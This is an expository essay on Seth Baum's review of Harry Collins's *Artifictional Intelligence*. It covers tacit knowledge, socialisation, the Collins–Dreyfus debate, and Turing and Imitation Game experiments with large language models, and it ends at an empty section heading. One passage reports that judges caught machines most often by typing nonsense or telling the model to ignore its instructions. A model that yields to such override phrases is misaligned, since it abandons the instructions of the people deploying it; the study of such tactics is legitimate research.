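# Seth Baum's review of Harry Collins on deep learning and human-level AI

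## Collins's book, Baum's review and the terms they use

Seth Baum's *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a five-page review of *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), a book by the sociologist of science Harry Collins. It appeared in *Metascience*, a journal that reviews books on the history and philosophy of science. Collins argues that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, cannot produce human-level intelligence, because people acquire their intelligence by living in a society and a computer that processes data does not. Baum thinks Collins is probably right about deep learning, but doubts that a machine would need as much social contact as Collins supposes. He also faults Collins for treating AI as a scientific project while paying too little attention to its ethics.

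Polity Press published the book in September 2018, according to the record in REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. Baum dates it 2019. The discrepancy matters only because language AI was changing fast in those years and Collins wrote before most of the change.

### The two authors

Collins came to AI from watching scientists at work. For a master's thesis in 1970, he studied a laboratory group that was trying to replicate a new type of laser. He told Physics Today (2021) that he came to think science "is more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on facts and formulae. He then spent about 45 years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that Einstein predicted. In an essay for the LSE, he says he started in 1972, when many people thought the search was a fool's errand, and he stayed until after the physicists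 announced a detection in 2016. Meanwhile, in *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that machines are limited because nobody can reproduce in symbols what every community knows. He was criticizing expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their answers as rules.

Baum is co-founder and executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies extreme threats such as nuclear war and runaway AI. He specialises in quantitative risk analysis of events that have never happened. According to his list of publications (2026), before reviewing Collins he had surveyed experts on when human-level AI might arrive (2011), mapped the projects to build it (2017) and modelled how a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe (2017). He later published a risk analysis of large language models (2024). When he read the book, he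 had therefore spent a decade studying what advanced AI might do to the world, whereas Collins was interested in what the attempt to build it can teach about human knowledge.

### Terms

Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units joined by adjustable weights, to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes the training as a long series of guesses. The network receives an input, such as a grid of pixels that a person would read as the letter A, and at first produces a more or less random output. A signal marks the better outputs, the weights shift to make those outputs likelier, and the cycle repeats until performance is good. In practice, training is less hit-and-miss than this description suggests, because the procedure calculates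 which small change to each weight would reduce the error. Deep learning differs from the expert systems that Collins attacked in 1990 in that nobody writes down the rules.

A large language model, or LLM, is a deep learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then usually train it further on human feedback and on tasks. ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public after OpenAI released it in November 2022, four years after Collins's book and two after Baum's review.

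Human-level AI is AI that matches human thought and behaviour. For Collins this means above all human use of language, and he defines the threshold fairly exactly. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) restates the book's six-level scale. The dispute is over the step from Level II to Level III. A Level II machine does a job that a person used to do, and people correct its shortcomings without noticing. Collins's example is a calculator that converts a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres. The user reads this as 175, because a person's height doesn't stay constant to that precision from one breath to the next. A Level III machine would make allowances for people's mumbled or half-finished speech as easily as they make allowances for its output. Collins placed the AI of 2020 at the top of Level II, with a very large jump still needed to reach Level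 III.

Baum uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. This is a different target from the fluent conversation Collins has in mind. A system could reason well about physics, law and logistics and still miss the point of a joke between colleagues. This difference may explain part of their disagreement over how much social contact a machine needs, since Baum draws on a survey of AGI experts.

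In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Collins accepts the test as a measure of success only in demanding versions, with skilled judges and wide-ranging questions. He also runs a version with only people, the Imitation Game, in which a member of one social group tries to pass as a member of another while someone from that second group asks questions. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that Collins has twice passed as a gravitational wave physicist.

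The Imitation Game is meant to expose tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and which they often gain only by being among those who have it. Collins gives an example in his essay for the LSE. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the founder of gravitational wave detection, published a physics journal paper that, if true, was of Nobel Prize significance. Collins spent weeks asking physicists in the field what they thought of it and could not find one who had read it. Weber's standing had fallen so low that they all knew to ignore his work, and an outsider could not have learned this from the paper. Collins calls the way people pick up such knowledge socialisation, meaning that they learn a group's language, judgements and habits by living or working within it.

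Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in another sense. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on AI-generated science, cites an argument by Budding that LLMs can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Davies's definition concerns the structure of a system's internal states, so a machine could meet it without belonging to any community. Budding could therefore be right without refuting Collins's claim.

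### Collins's thesis and Baum's verdict

Collins holds that human intelligence is a property of societies, and that individual brains draw on it. People learn what a cricket bat is, or which papers to ignore, from the groups they live in. Deep learning finds patterns in the records these groups leave behind. Collins thinks this will never be enough for human-level language, which would require a machine to take part in social life. "Artificial intelligence is not about building a brain, it's about building a society," he told Justin Richards in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing. In the book, he also worries less about brilliant machines dominating people than about what he calls the Surrender, in which people defer to computers less capable than themselves.

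According to Baum, Collins's thesis is that deep learning is "fundamentally incapable" of human-level intelligence. Collins was less definite in his 2021 article. He wrote that the deep learning community might get there through a huge increase in "artificial brain capacity", or might not, and that he would be delighted to see a machine reach Level III. He is firm about the standard a machine must meet, but less so about which methods will meet it.

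On the limits of deep learning in language, Baum's verdict is that Collins's argument "is probably correct". On the need to take part in society he leans the other way. He suspects that advanced AI can do with relatively little interaction, though he calls the matter difficult to resolve. He would send readers first to *Rebooting AI* (2019), by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, for a fuller critique of deep learning, and to Collins as a supplement on sociology and language. The contribution he credits is an outside view from sociology, a discipline with little presence in a field that computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers dominate. Against it he sets four concerns:

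- Collins has weak contact with AI research, says little about alternatives to deep learning, and fills about half of a short bibliography with his own publications.
- He treats AI too much as a scientific endeavour and too little as a field with ethical and social consequences.
- He concentrates on the long-term prospects of AI, which leaves little for readers who care about present systems.
- He ranks language above all other cognitive skills, where other researchers stress common sense or ethics.

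Baum calls the book's limited engagement with AI research and its neglect of ethics major shortcomings. He makes his other two criticisms more gently, and he agrees with Collins that long-term AI deserves attention now.

Baum's sharpest complaint is about ethics. Collins would like AI to operate more like gravitational physics, and Baum calls this "bad advice" for a field that is already struggling to take its social impact seriously. The 2021 article makes clearer that Collins admires physics for its habit of self-criticism. The gravitational wave team saw a promising signal in September 2015 and spent five months trying to find fault with it before announcing anything. Collins thinks AI companies do the reverse. A field could be self-critical and attend to ethics as well, so Baum's objection goes too far on this point. Collins also wants a more honest science of AI for the public's sake,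 because he thinks democracies need science as a check on populist politicians. Still, Baum did not misjudge Collins's attitude to ethics as a subject. Collins told Richards that some ethical oversight is necessary but that he was "fed up with all this ethical stuff", and that many people who are obsessed with it are "scoundrels".

### Language AI from 2018 to 2020

When Collins was writing, most people encountered language AI through translation services or voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Google Translate handled common phrases well and rare ones badly, which both Collins and Baum tested themselves. The most spectacular successes were in games. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had taught itself within days to play chess and Go better than any human, but both games have fixed rules and a fixed end. Many specialists also had doubts about deep learning. Gary Marcus wrote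 in *Deep Learning* (2018) that it "may well be approaching a wall".

One standard measure of the gap was the Winograd schema, a sentence containing a pronoun whose referent is clear from the meaning but not from the grammar. In "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small", people know from everyday experience that "it" is the suitcase. Collins emphasized these sentences in the book. He later recalled that when a contest in New York used them, AI companies either refused to enter or saw their machines perform "abjectly".

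Two years after the book came out, machines were getting about 90% of such sentences right. Davis gave Collins the figure in September 2020, and Collins reported it in a footnote and a postscript to his 2021 article. Much of the improvement was credited to GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had announced that May. Collins was not persuaded. He noted that people score close to 100% and attributed the improvement to ad hoc engineering, which he likened to Band-aids. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, but they got access unofficially and found that it still failed on simple common-sense questions.

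Baum finished his review in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 was announced, and it does not discuss any language models. He judged Collins's forecast "probably correct", which was reasonable given what most people could see that summer, and Marcus and Davis, who were well informed, held similar views. But a bigger system of the kind Collins thought inadequate had already mostly beaten one of the tests he had chosen to show how far machines had to go. A reader in 2020 who knew this had grounds for being less confident in the forecast than Collins or Baum was.

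### Other reviewers

Most reviewers were friendlier than Baum, at least in the excerpts the publisher chose. The bookseller Bokus's page for the book carries praise from *Nature*, *AI & Society* and *Contemporary Sociology*, and one sentence from Baum: "Collins has provided a distinctive perspective to the conversation on AI." The next sentence in the review adds the condition that readers recognise how this perspective fits into the broader study of AI.

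Simon Cocking, in *Irish Tech News*, found the book openly oppositional but well researched for an outsider's work, and noted Collins's admission that some of his predictions might be plain wrong. The Norwegian paper *Ny Tid* praised the book's patient, point-by-point scepticism and observed that the consequences of the Surrender lie outside its scope. Baum makes much the same point less patiently. Psychologists have studied undue deference to computers for years as automation bias, but Collins uses none of their work, and Baum thinks the Surrender should not have been in the title.

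Chris Timms's *Computer says* (2018), written for the British Psychological Society, is the review closest to Baum's in its reservations. Timms was persuaded that human-like AI is distant, but he objected that Collins applies "sociology in isolation" and so leaves out how intelligence evolved in living things and how it relates to learning and motivation. Even the index omits the word "intelligence". Baum's remark about the self-citing bibliography points to the same narrowness, though he finds computer science lacking, while Timms wants biology and psychology. Timms also disputed the danger that Collins describes. He argued that an airline's computer that rejects a ticket because "Harry" and "Harold" do not match is neither stupid nor clever, since it applies rules that people devised, and that the danger lies in the power such systems give to large organisations.

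## The argument that intelligence must be learned inside a society

Collins begins his argument with people and turns to machines only at the end. He thinks AI researchers tend to treat intelligence as something a brain produces by itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, describes the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. In his interview with Richards, Collins accepts that description for the sake of argument and adds one more level at the top: the pattern recognisers in the heads of everyone the person associates with. Someone who grew up where nobody plays cricket has no pattern at that level for recognising a cricket bat, however good the rest of the hierarchy is.

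The second step is that people fill this top level by socialisation. Collins compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is dipped in. He pictures a society as groups nested inside groups, like the florets of a cauliflower. At the top are things that nearly everyone learns, such as the native language and the difference between truth and lies. Further down are smaller groups, such as chemists, cricketers and gravitational wave physicists. A group in this sense has something a newcomer must learn. People who wear shoelaces don't form one. Anybody could pass as a shoelace-wearer by lying, but it is much harder to pass as a chemist when questioned by one.

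Third, much of what newcomers learn is tacit. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne 2026) gives the example of an early carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, which kept one wire short. They did not need to know that the wire's length mattered. Physicists later explained the difference and wrote it down. Collins calls tacit knowledge that can be made explicit in this way relational. He contrasts it with collective tacit knowledge, such as a field's sense of which work deserves attention, which comes only with immersion in the group.

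Collins concludes from this that a machine that only processes data about a society will miss what the group has not written down and will be unable to distinguish trustworthy written sources from untrustworthy ones. In lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, he considers a machine that keeps itself up to date by scanning the internet. He points out that Google's ranking favors popular pages, so such a machine might decide against vaccinating children. Scientists judge a source partly by knowing people in the field personally.

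Collins's argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. In 2024 he reasoned that because humans acquire knowledge through socialisation, a machine able to stand in for a human must be capable of socialisation too. This follows only if there is no other way to gain the same competence. Collins can cite feral children, who do not develop normal human abilities, but their case shows only what human brains need. In 2021 he also allowed that a machine might reach human-level intelligence with inner workings quite unlike a brain's. He gives too little argument for why such a machine would still have to learn as humans do.

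### The sociologist's method and the dispute with Dreyfus

Collins bases his model of how a machine might succeed on his own profession, sociology. Sociologists often join the group they study, and as Baum explains, the researcher becomes the measuring instrument. The work is done when the sociologist can make nearly the same everyday judgements as a member. By 2000 Collins could hold a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave project, about whether the team understood the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. He has also passed as a physicist under questioning. Baum regards this analogy as the sort of distinctive contribution Collins makes to AI. It shows that immersion can work for an adult who already speaks the language and has had an ordinary upbringing, but not that immersion is the only way to learn.

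Collins learned to talk physics without doing any physics, an ability he named interactional expertise. This idea led him to disagree with Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who was then the best-known outside critic of AI. Dreyfus had argued since 1967 that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Collins thinks Dreyfus confuses the group with the individual. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) argues that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that one member can learn it without having such a body.

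Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea to Collins's 1996 review of Dreyfus. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins agrees, but attributes this to the lion living among other lions, which have no use for chairs. He argues that a cub with a gift for conversation, if raised among people, could learn to talk about chairs as they do, regardless of the shape of its legs.

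The human example is Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth and had never fed herself, yet Sacks found her eloquent and highly intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against Dreyfus. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but still denied that anyone could socialise a computer. Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, replied that the crucial point was that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks is not a reliable source here, because he was writing for a different purpose. Better evidence comes from the imitation games they ran with blind people in 2007. They expected to find the point at which understanding through talk alone fails, but did not find it. They have since come to think that some conditions present from birth affect early brain development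 enough to require a change to the theory.

The two sides never quite settled the question. *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) presents their debate in four parts. In it, Dreyfus granted that both sides had a point but insisted that full understanding needs bodily engagement. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, then objected that Dreyfus had never ruled out every possible form of AI. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, restated that a machine must be part of "lived social life" but needs only a minimal body. He requires human-like bodies only for a whole society of machines that develops a human-like culture by itself. In 2021, he wrote that talking dogs could not keep a word for cricket bat in use unless they stayed in touch with people.

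For AI, the dispute is about what embedding a machine in society would require. If Dreyfus is right, human-like understanding depends on advances in robotics, but if Collins is right, conversation might be enough. Baum reports that Collins does consider human-like robots in the book, because people bond over meals. Most of what Collins has written about Madeleine and the lion supports the conversation view instead, which puts him closer to Baum than the review suggests. Collins and Baum still disagree about how much contact a machine needs and whether it must be face to face.

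### Two claims in one argument

The review presents as one argument two claims that are easier to assess apart:

- (a) Deep learning cannot master human language.
- (b) An AI must take part in society in order to master it.

The book links (a) and (b) through a third claim. The website Conversational Leadership quotes Collins as holding that no computer will be fluent in a language unless it is fully embedded in human society, which is (b), and that incremental progress on current techniques will not achieve that. Together, these claims imply (a), at least for deep learning as it stood in 2018.

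Baum leans towards (a) and against (b). These positions are consistent, but he cannot be accepting (a) for Collins's main reason. His reasons are technical. He says deep learning struggles when data are scarce or situations are new, and that it handles conceptual relations badly, such as a dog being a type of animal. Marcus and Davis wanted to build explicit common-sense knowledge into programs as a foundation for later learning. If such a program became fluent without joining a human group, (b) would be false, but (a) could still be true.

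The opposite case is just as possible. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a large language model among gravitational wave physicists, where it might pick up understanding from their talk as Collins did. If it became fluent that way and no model could do so from text alone, (b) would be true and (a) false. The technique would be good enough, and text-only models would have failed because of what they were exposed to. A deep learning system that mastered language from text alone would refute both claims.

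It is also unclear whether language or social embedding comes first. Timms understood the book to say that AI will never embed itself in human culture until it can use language flexibly, whereas (b) makes embedding the condition for language. Children gradually acquire both together. A machine might do so too, but then embedding is a matter of degree, and Collins needs to explain how much is enough.

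### The fringe physics paper

Collins's best evidence that experts depend on tacit knowledge comes from a paper they declined to study. Late in 2010 a university physicist, whom he calls John Clapham, sent him an article from *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that LIGO, the billion-dollar search for gravitational waves, could never detect them, because its light travels through a vacuum and the effect would appear only in a dielectric, an insulating medium. The article looked professional, even to a physicist in the field. Collins expected gravitational wave physicists to ignore it anyway, as they had ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, and he emailed it to a dozen of them with a questionnaire.

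Collins reports in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that ten replied, and none intended to study the paper further. Eight had never heard of the journal, nine had never heard of the author, and nobody knew the paper. Those who looked Clapham up found that he had published little outside fringe journals. Four complained that he mostly cited himself and a small circle of obscure papers, and one called it a paper from "planet [Clapham]". Several recognised an attack on relativity, a kind of argument physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. One found the style of the abstract "completely nutty". Only one, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds.

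Collins turned these answers into a list of eight reasons and tried to apply them himself. Despite his decades in the field, he could not use most of them. He had not heard of the journal either, but he could not conclude anything from this because he did not know which journals a physicist should have heard of. Similarly, the author's thin record is informative only to someone who knows what a normal record looks like. Collins thought an outsider might learn to spot the inbred citations, but that it would be hard to turn this into a rule. One respondent remarked that Collins cites himself about as often as Clapham does. The only sign Collins recognised unaided was that the attack on relativity was stale.

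The study shows clearly that physicists reject papers without working through the equations. It is less convincing on how much of their reasoning is tacit. The first reason on the list, that training steers a physicist's attention, came from Collins's own theory. His questionnaire more or less supplied three others by asking whether people had heard of the journal, the author and the paper. Some respondents also relied on web searches that anyone could have done. But an experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham and saw "no obvious red flags", so interpreting the search results evidently takes some background.

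Collins and Thorne apply the study to LLMs. They argue that the models cannot learn these judgements as physicists do, because physicists pass them on mainly in conversation within small groups that do not include machines. A model might happen to find similar criteria through patterns in the written record, but they think physicists would be uncomfortable relying on those, since statistics would count against every radical new idea. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the ten physicists were themselves prepared to risk missing what one of them called "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne base their argument on where the models get their data and do not report giving Clapham's paper to one. Collins had also suggested in the original study that experts could tell outsiders what criteria they use, and his list has been in print for years, so a model can learn from it.

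### Baum's objections on algorithms and language

Baum found little in the book about algorithms that might do better than deep learning, but Collins offered a guess in 2021. He thought the most promising route was to build better hierarchical pattern recognisers, though he added that this was outside his expertise and that his hunch was "not worth much". The guess is hard to reconcile with (a), because a deep network is itself a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, so Collins seems to be recommending an improved version of the approach he doubts.

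Collins gave a fuller answer in 2024, to a referee who had called his work out of date. He admitted that he was not immersed in the technology and wished he understood the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. But he argued that he is an expert on human knowledge, and that an outside critic can act as a "red team" by saying that the builders will never manage one thing without first doing another. If the critic is wrong, he argued, everyone learns something. He cited Dreyfus, who wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster but, in Collins's view, helped people see that the winning programs did not play as humans do. This is a reasonable defence of outside criticism, and Baum also thinks Dreyfus's record is a reason to listen to outsiders, but it does not meet the objection. Collins may know what a machine has to achieve because he knows how people learn,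 but he needs some knowledge of a particular technique to forecast that it will fail.

Collins ranks language highest because it makes culture possible and so sets humans apart from other animals. Baum answers that this distinction matters less for AI, though he says the question is beyond his expertise and offers only an intuition. In the 2024 paper, Collins replies, in effect, by defining AI as an attempt to reproduce human intelligence, which succeeds if a machine can take a person's place without anyone noticing. If AI meant any machine that out-thinks people in some respect, he argues, it would have arrived with the slide rule. Conversation is the obvious way to test whether a machine can pass as a person, so his emphasis on language is justified within his own project. But a system could be very useful or very dangerous without passing as a person, and Baum worries about such systems.

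### How Collins revised the argument in 2024

Collins conceded a good deal in the 2024 paper, by which time ChatGPT was in wide use. He wrote that neural networks now undergo "something much closer to human socialisation" than earlier programs did. They find the patterns that people have put into language, and in principle they can keep up as the language changes. He had already suspected in the slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences that the sociological critique was "becoming less secure". In 2021 he called the racism and sexism that machines absorb from the internet a triumph for deep learning, because absorbing them showed a capacity for socialisation.

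On Collins's revised account, LLMs lack the early part of human socialisation, which he divides into three stages. In the primary stage, at home, a child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts. The secondary stage, at school, adds written language and early technical ideas. The tertiary stage, in higher education or an apprenticeship, adds a specialist's language and skills. An LLM starts most of the way through the secondary stage, and only with what is on the internet.

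Collins thinks the missing first stage is where people acquire a sense of truth. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. He speculates that if the name kept changing, the child might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. But the internet contains every opinion. A model that calculates probabilities over all of it will write fluently, because nearly everyone it learns from does, but it will not reliably get the facts right. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One apparently did not exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books. He does not think consciousness would help, because a newborn who could somehow read but had only the internet to learn from would be no better off.

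The companies then try to supply the missing upbringing. People rank a model's answers or label examples of toxic text, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Collins says LLMs are "retrospectively socialised" in this way, with the programmers as surrogate parents. He doubts that this training can replace a childhood. To have a human-like moral compass, he says, a machine would need to grow up in a family, as some apes did when researchers tried to teach them language. It would also have to understand speech and recognise objects, which he no longer thinks is out of reach.

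The explanation is plausible in outline, but it understates how much stability there is in text. People disagree online about vaccines, but hardly anyone disagrees about what a rattle is, and a model can learn from that agreement. The revision also changes what (b) is about. In 2018 Collins said that a machine needed society to become fluent, whereas in 2024 he grants LLMs a great deal of fluency and says they need a home to care about truth. The later claim may be right, but it makes (a) look much weaker.

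### Tacit knowledge inside the network

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, works out what it would take for an LLM to have tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense, and argues that some probably do. For Davies, writing in 1990, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour, but nobody can simply read the rule off. Such a system falls between an expert system, whose explicit rules a programmer can read, and a system that merely behaves as if it followed a rule, perhaps because it has memorised every case.

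Davies set three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, inputs that share a meaning must pass through a common mechanism, so that every question about where the Eiffel Tower stands depends on the same internal cause. Third, those inputs must share some property that sends them to that mechanism. Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" a little differently in each context. Budding relaxes that condition. LLMs represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough to route related inputs the same way.

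Her main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question too, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases or leave unrelated answers unchanged, and another team found that altering other parts of the model worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's group had found where the model stores the fact.

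The Eiffel Tower's location is about as explicit as knowledge gets in Collins's sense, since any guidebook includes it, but it counts as tacit for Davies because of how the network stores it. Researchers test for Davies's kind of tacit knowledge by altering the network and observing what else changes, while a member of a social group tests for Collins's kind by asking questions that an outsider would get wrong. A model could pass the first test on thousands of facts and still lack tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, such as knowing which physics papers to ignore.

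Budding's argument does more to weaken Baum's case for (a). Baum wrote that deep learning translates badly because it has no internal model of what a sentence is about, and he specified that he meant a computational representation, not conscious awareness. A structure that makes a model answer consistently about the Eiffel Tower, however the question is worded, is at least a modest example of the kind of representation he thought was missing.

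## Tests of machine language: translation, imitation and new puzzles

Baum's remark about internal models comes from his discussion of a translation test. Collins used Google Translate to turn English phrases into another language and back. One phrase was "I field at short leg", which refers to a cricket fielding position close to the batter. Baum reports that the phrase came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are spoken in places where cricket is popular. It came back from French as "I plant with short leg" and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". Google keeps changing the system, and when Baum tried the Chinese version himself, he got "I am in short leg field".

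According to Baum, deep learning translates well when many people have written comparable phrases in both languages, and badly when they haven't, because it has no internal model to use instead. Baum is American and doesn't know what a short leg is, but he could tell that his own result was wrong because "field" had changed from a verb to a noun. He concludes that deep learning translation lacks a conception of grammar, "let alone a conception of cricket".

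The shortage of examples is a plausible cause, although one phrase and four languages are little evidence for it. The rest of the inference is weaker. Baum spotted the error because he had the English original. The system had only the Chinese sentence when translating back, and if the mistake was already there, a faithful translator would have repeated it. A round trip can also succeed without any grasp of meaning, if the system renders "short leg" in Hindi as a pair of borrowed words and then converts them back. "I'm on short legs" is a grammatical English sentence, so the system evidently had some working equivalent of English grammar, even though it got the meaning wrong.

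Inferring a limit of deep learning from Google Translate's errors around 2020 is a much bigger step, and Baum's own explanation counts against it, because if the errors come from a shortage of examples, more text should reduce them. An LLM could in principle learn about short leg from English writing on cricket and use that when it writes French, even if few French authors have mentioned the position. Collins's phrase is no longer a good test, because his book and Baum's review have published both the phrase and its mistranslations. A fair retest would need expressions that nobody has used as an example.

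### The test Collins wants, and the one he passed

Collins would measure a machine's success by conversation. He accepts that machines have passed some versions of the Turing test but argues that those versions were too easy, and Baum finds this persuasive. A demanding test would need skilled judges, wide-ranging questions and long sessions. In a 1990 passage that Collins and Evans quote, Collins says such a test shows how well a machine fits into a network of people "without strain", which is also how people judge one another.

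Collins's argument with Barry Barish about detector noise illustrates the standard. Barish said that the 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, so the four-kilometre detectors would reach their target through their extra length alone. Collins broke off the transcript there and invited readers to work out what he said next. He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, which the big detectors would need to get enough light. It didn't, and Barish agreed that adding it might create new noise, but he considered this tedious engineering rather than a fundamental problem. Collins told readers that if they could not think of this question or an equally good reply, they had less command of the subject than he did, however well they had followed the explanation.

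Collins had spent nearly a decade in the field by the time he passed as a physicist in the Imitation Game. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and that nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his PhD. The experimenters also edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to find out what a person can learn from talk alone. But Collins passed a narrower test than the one he sets for machines, because his judges, though skilled, could not ask whatever they liked.

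Collins and Evans also say that someone can have interactional expertise without passing an imitation game, since real games are messy and few researchers get ten years of immersion. By the same reasoning, a machine that failed might still understand a good deal.

### Turing tests on large language models

The most thorough recent tests are in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The participants, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games. If judges choose the machine about half the time, they cannot tell it from a person. Some models received only brief instructions and background information, while others were also given the persona of an introverted young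 person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the judges, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new online workers.

| Machine | Persona | Length of game | Judges who chose the machine as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
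| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, calls the effect of earlier tests "strongly prompt-dependent" for this reason. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a fair answer to the question of whether deep learning can produce human-like conversation. It gives less reason for confidence in the models' social understanding, because they knew they were in a Turing test and still did not work out for themselves how to come across as human.

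These tests fall short of Collins's conditions. The judges could ask almost anything, but they made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Even the fifteen-minute limit, three times the usual one, is short. The judges also had no special skill, though those who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting the machines. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours, with experts in AI or psychology as judges.

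They found that judges were most accurate when doing something odd, such as hitting random keys, typing nonsense words or telling the machine to ignore its instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. The finding is still relevant to Collins, whose threshold for human-level AI is that a machine copes with broken and half-finished speech as people do. A good test would therefore include plenty of such speech.

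#### A longer test in Finnish

A Finnish experiment using the method Collins developed comes closer to what he wants. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges could ask anything but had to ask at least three questions. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write the prompt for its role so that their own skill at prompting would not affect the result. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

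They expected the model to fail. Finnish makes up a much smaller share of training text than English does, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In an earlier Imitation Game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But the judges did no better than chance, with 17 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

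The judges went wrong mainly by trusting style. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author 23 times and were right only twice. In Imitation Games between people, language has been the most reliable clue because outsiders don't quite speak like the group. Here the machine could write like the group, which the judges did not expect.

This counts against (b), the claim that an AI must take part in society to master language. It also counts against Baum's view that deep learning struggles where data are scarce, at least for a language with as much text as Finnish. But the evidence is far from conclusive. With only 36 verdicts, the judges' true rate of spotting the machine could be almost two in three. The games were long, but judges asked only about five questions on average, partly because everyone was also answering someone else's. The judges were lifelong members of the group,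 which is the kind of skill that matters most to Collins, but they were poor at guessing what an LLM can do. Judges who knew that it can write colloquial Finnish might have done better.

#### Specialist talk and speech

The machine did worse in a more specialised group. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a Turing test among rock climbers. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, the model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This could support Dreyfus, who thought understanding needed a body. Collins could reply that the model had only read about climbers, and he would expect someone who had spent years talking with them to manage without climbing. Jones and Bergen found, however, that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to catch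 a machine. They suggest that such answers are easy to imitate because people have written so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. People have presumably written much less about what frightens a climber halfway up a particular kind of route.

Speech is also harder for machines, or was until recently. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test of spoken dialogue in which human judges classified the dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. The result matters for Collins's argument because he thinks experts pass on most of what they know by talking. But a voice can sound artificial even when the words are right, so a machine can fail this test without misunderstanding the conversation.

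These experiments show that deep learning can produce ordinary conversation that ordinary people cannot distinguish from human conversation, in Finnish as well as English. But nobody in them faced expert questions about a small technical field from the people who work in it, as Collins did. In 2018 Collins would not have counted the results as enough, and he had said so in advance, so he can't fairly be accused of changing his standard afterward. Still, they are a good deal more than his account of deep learning would have led most readers to expect.

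### The Monty Hall puzzle after the apocalypse

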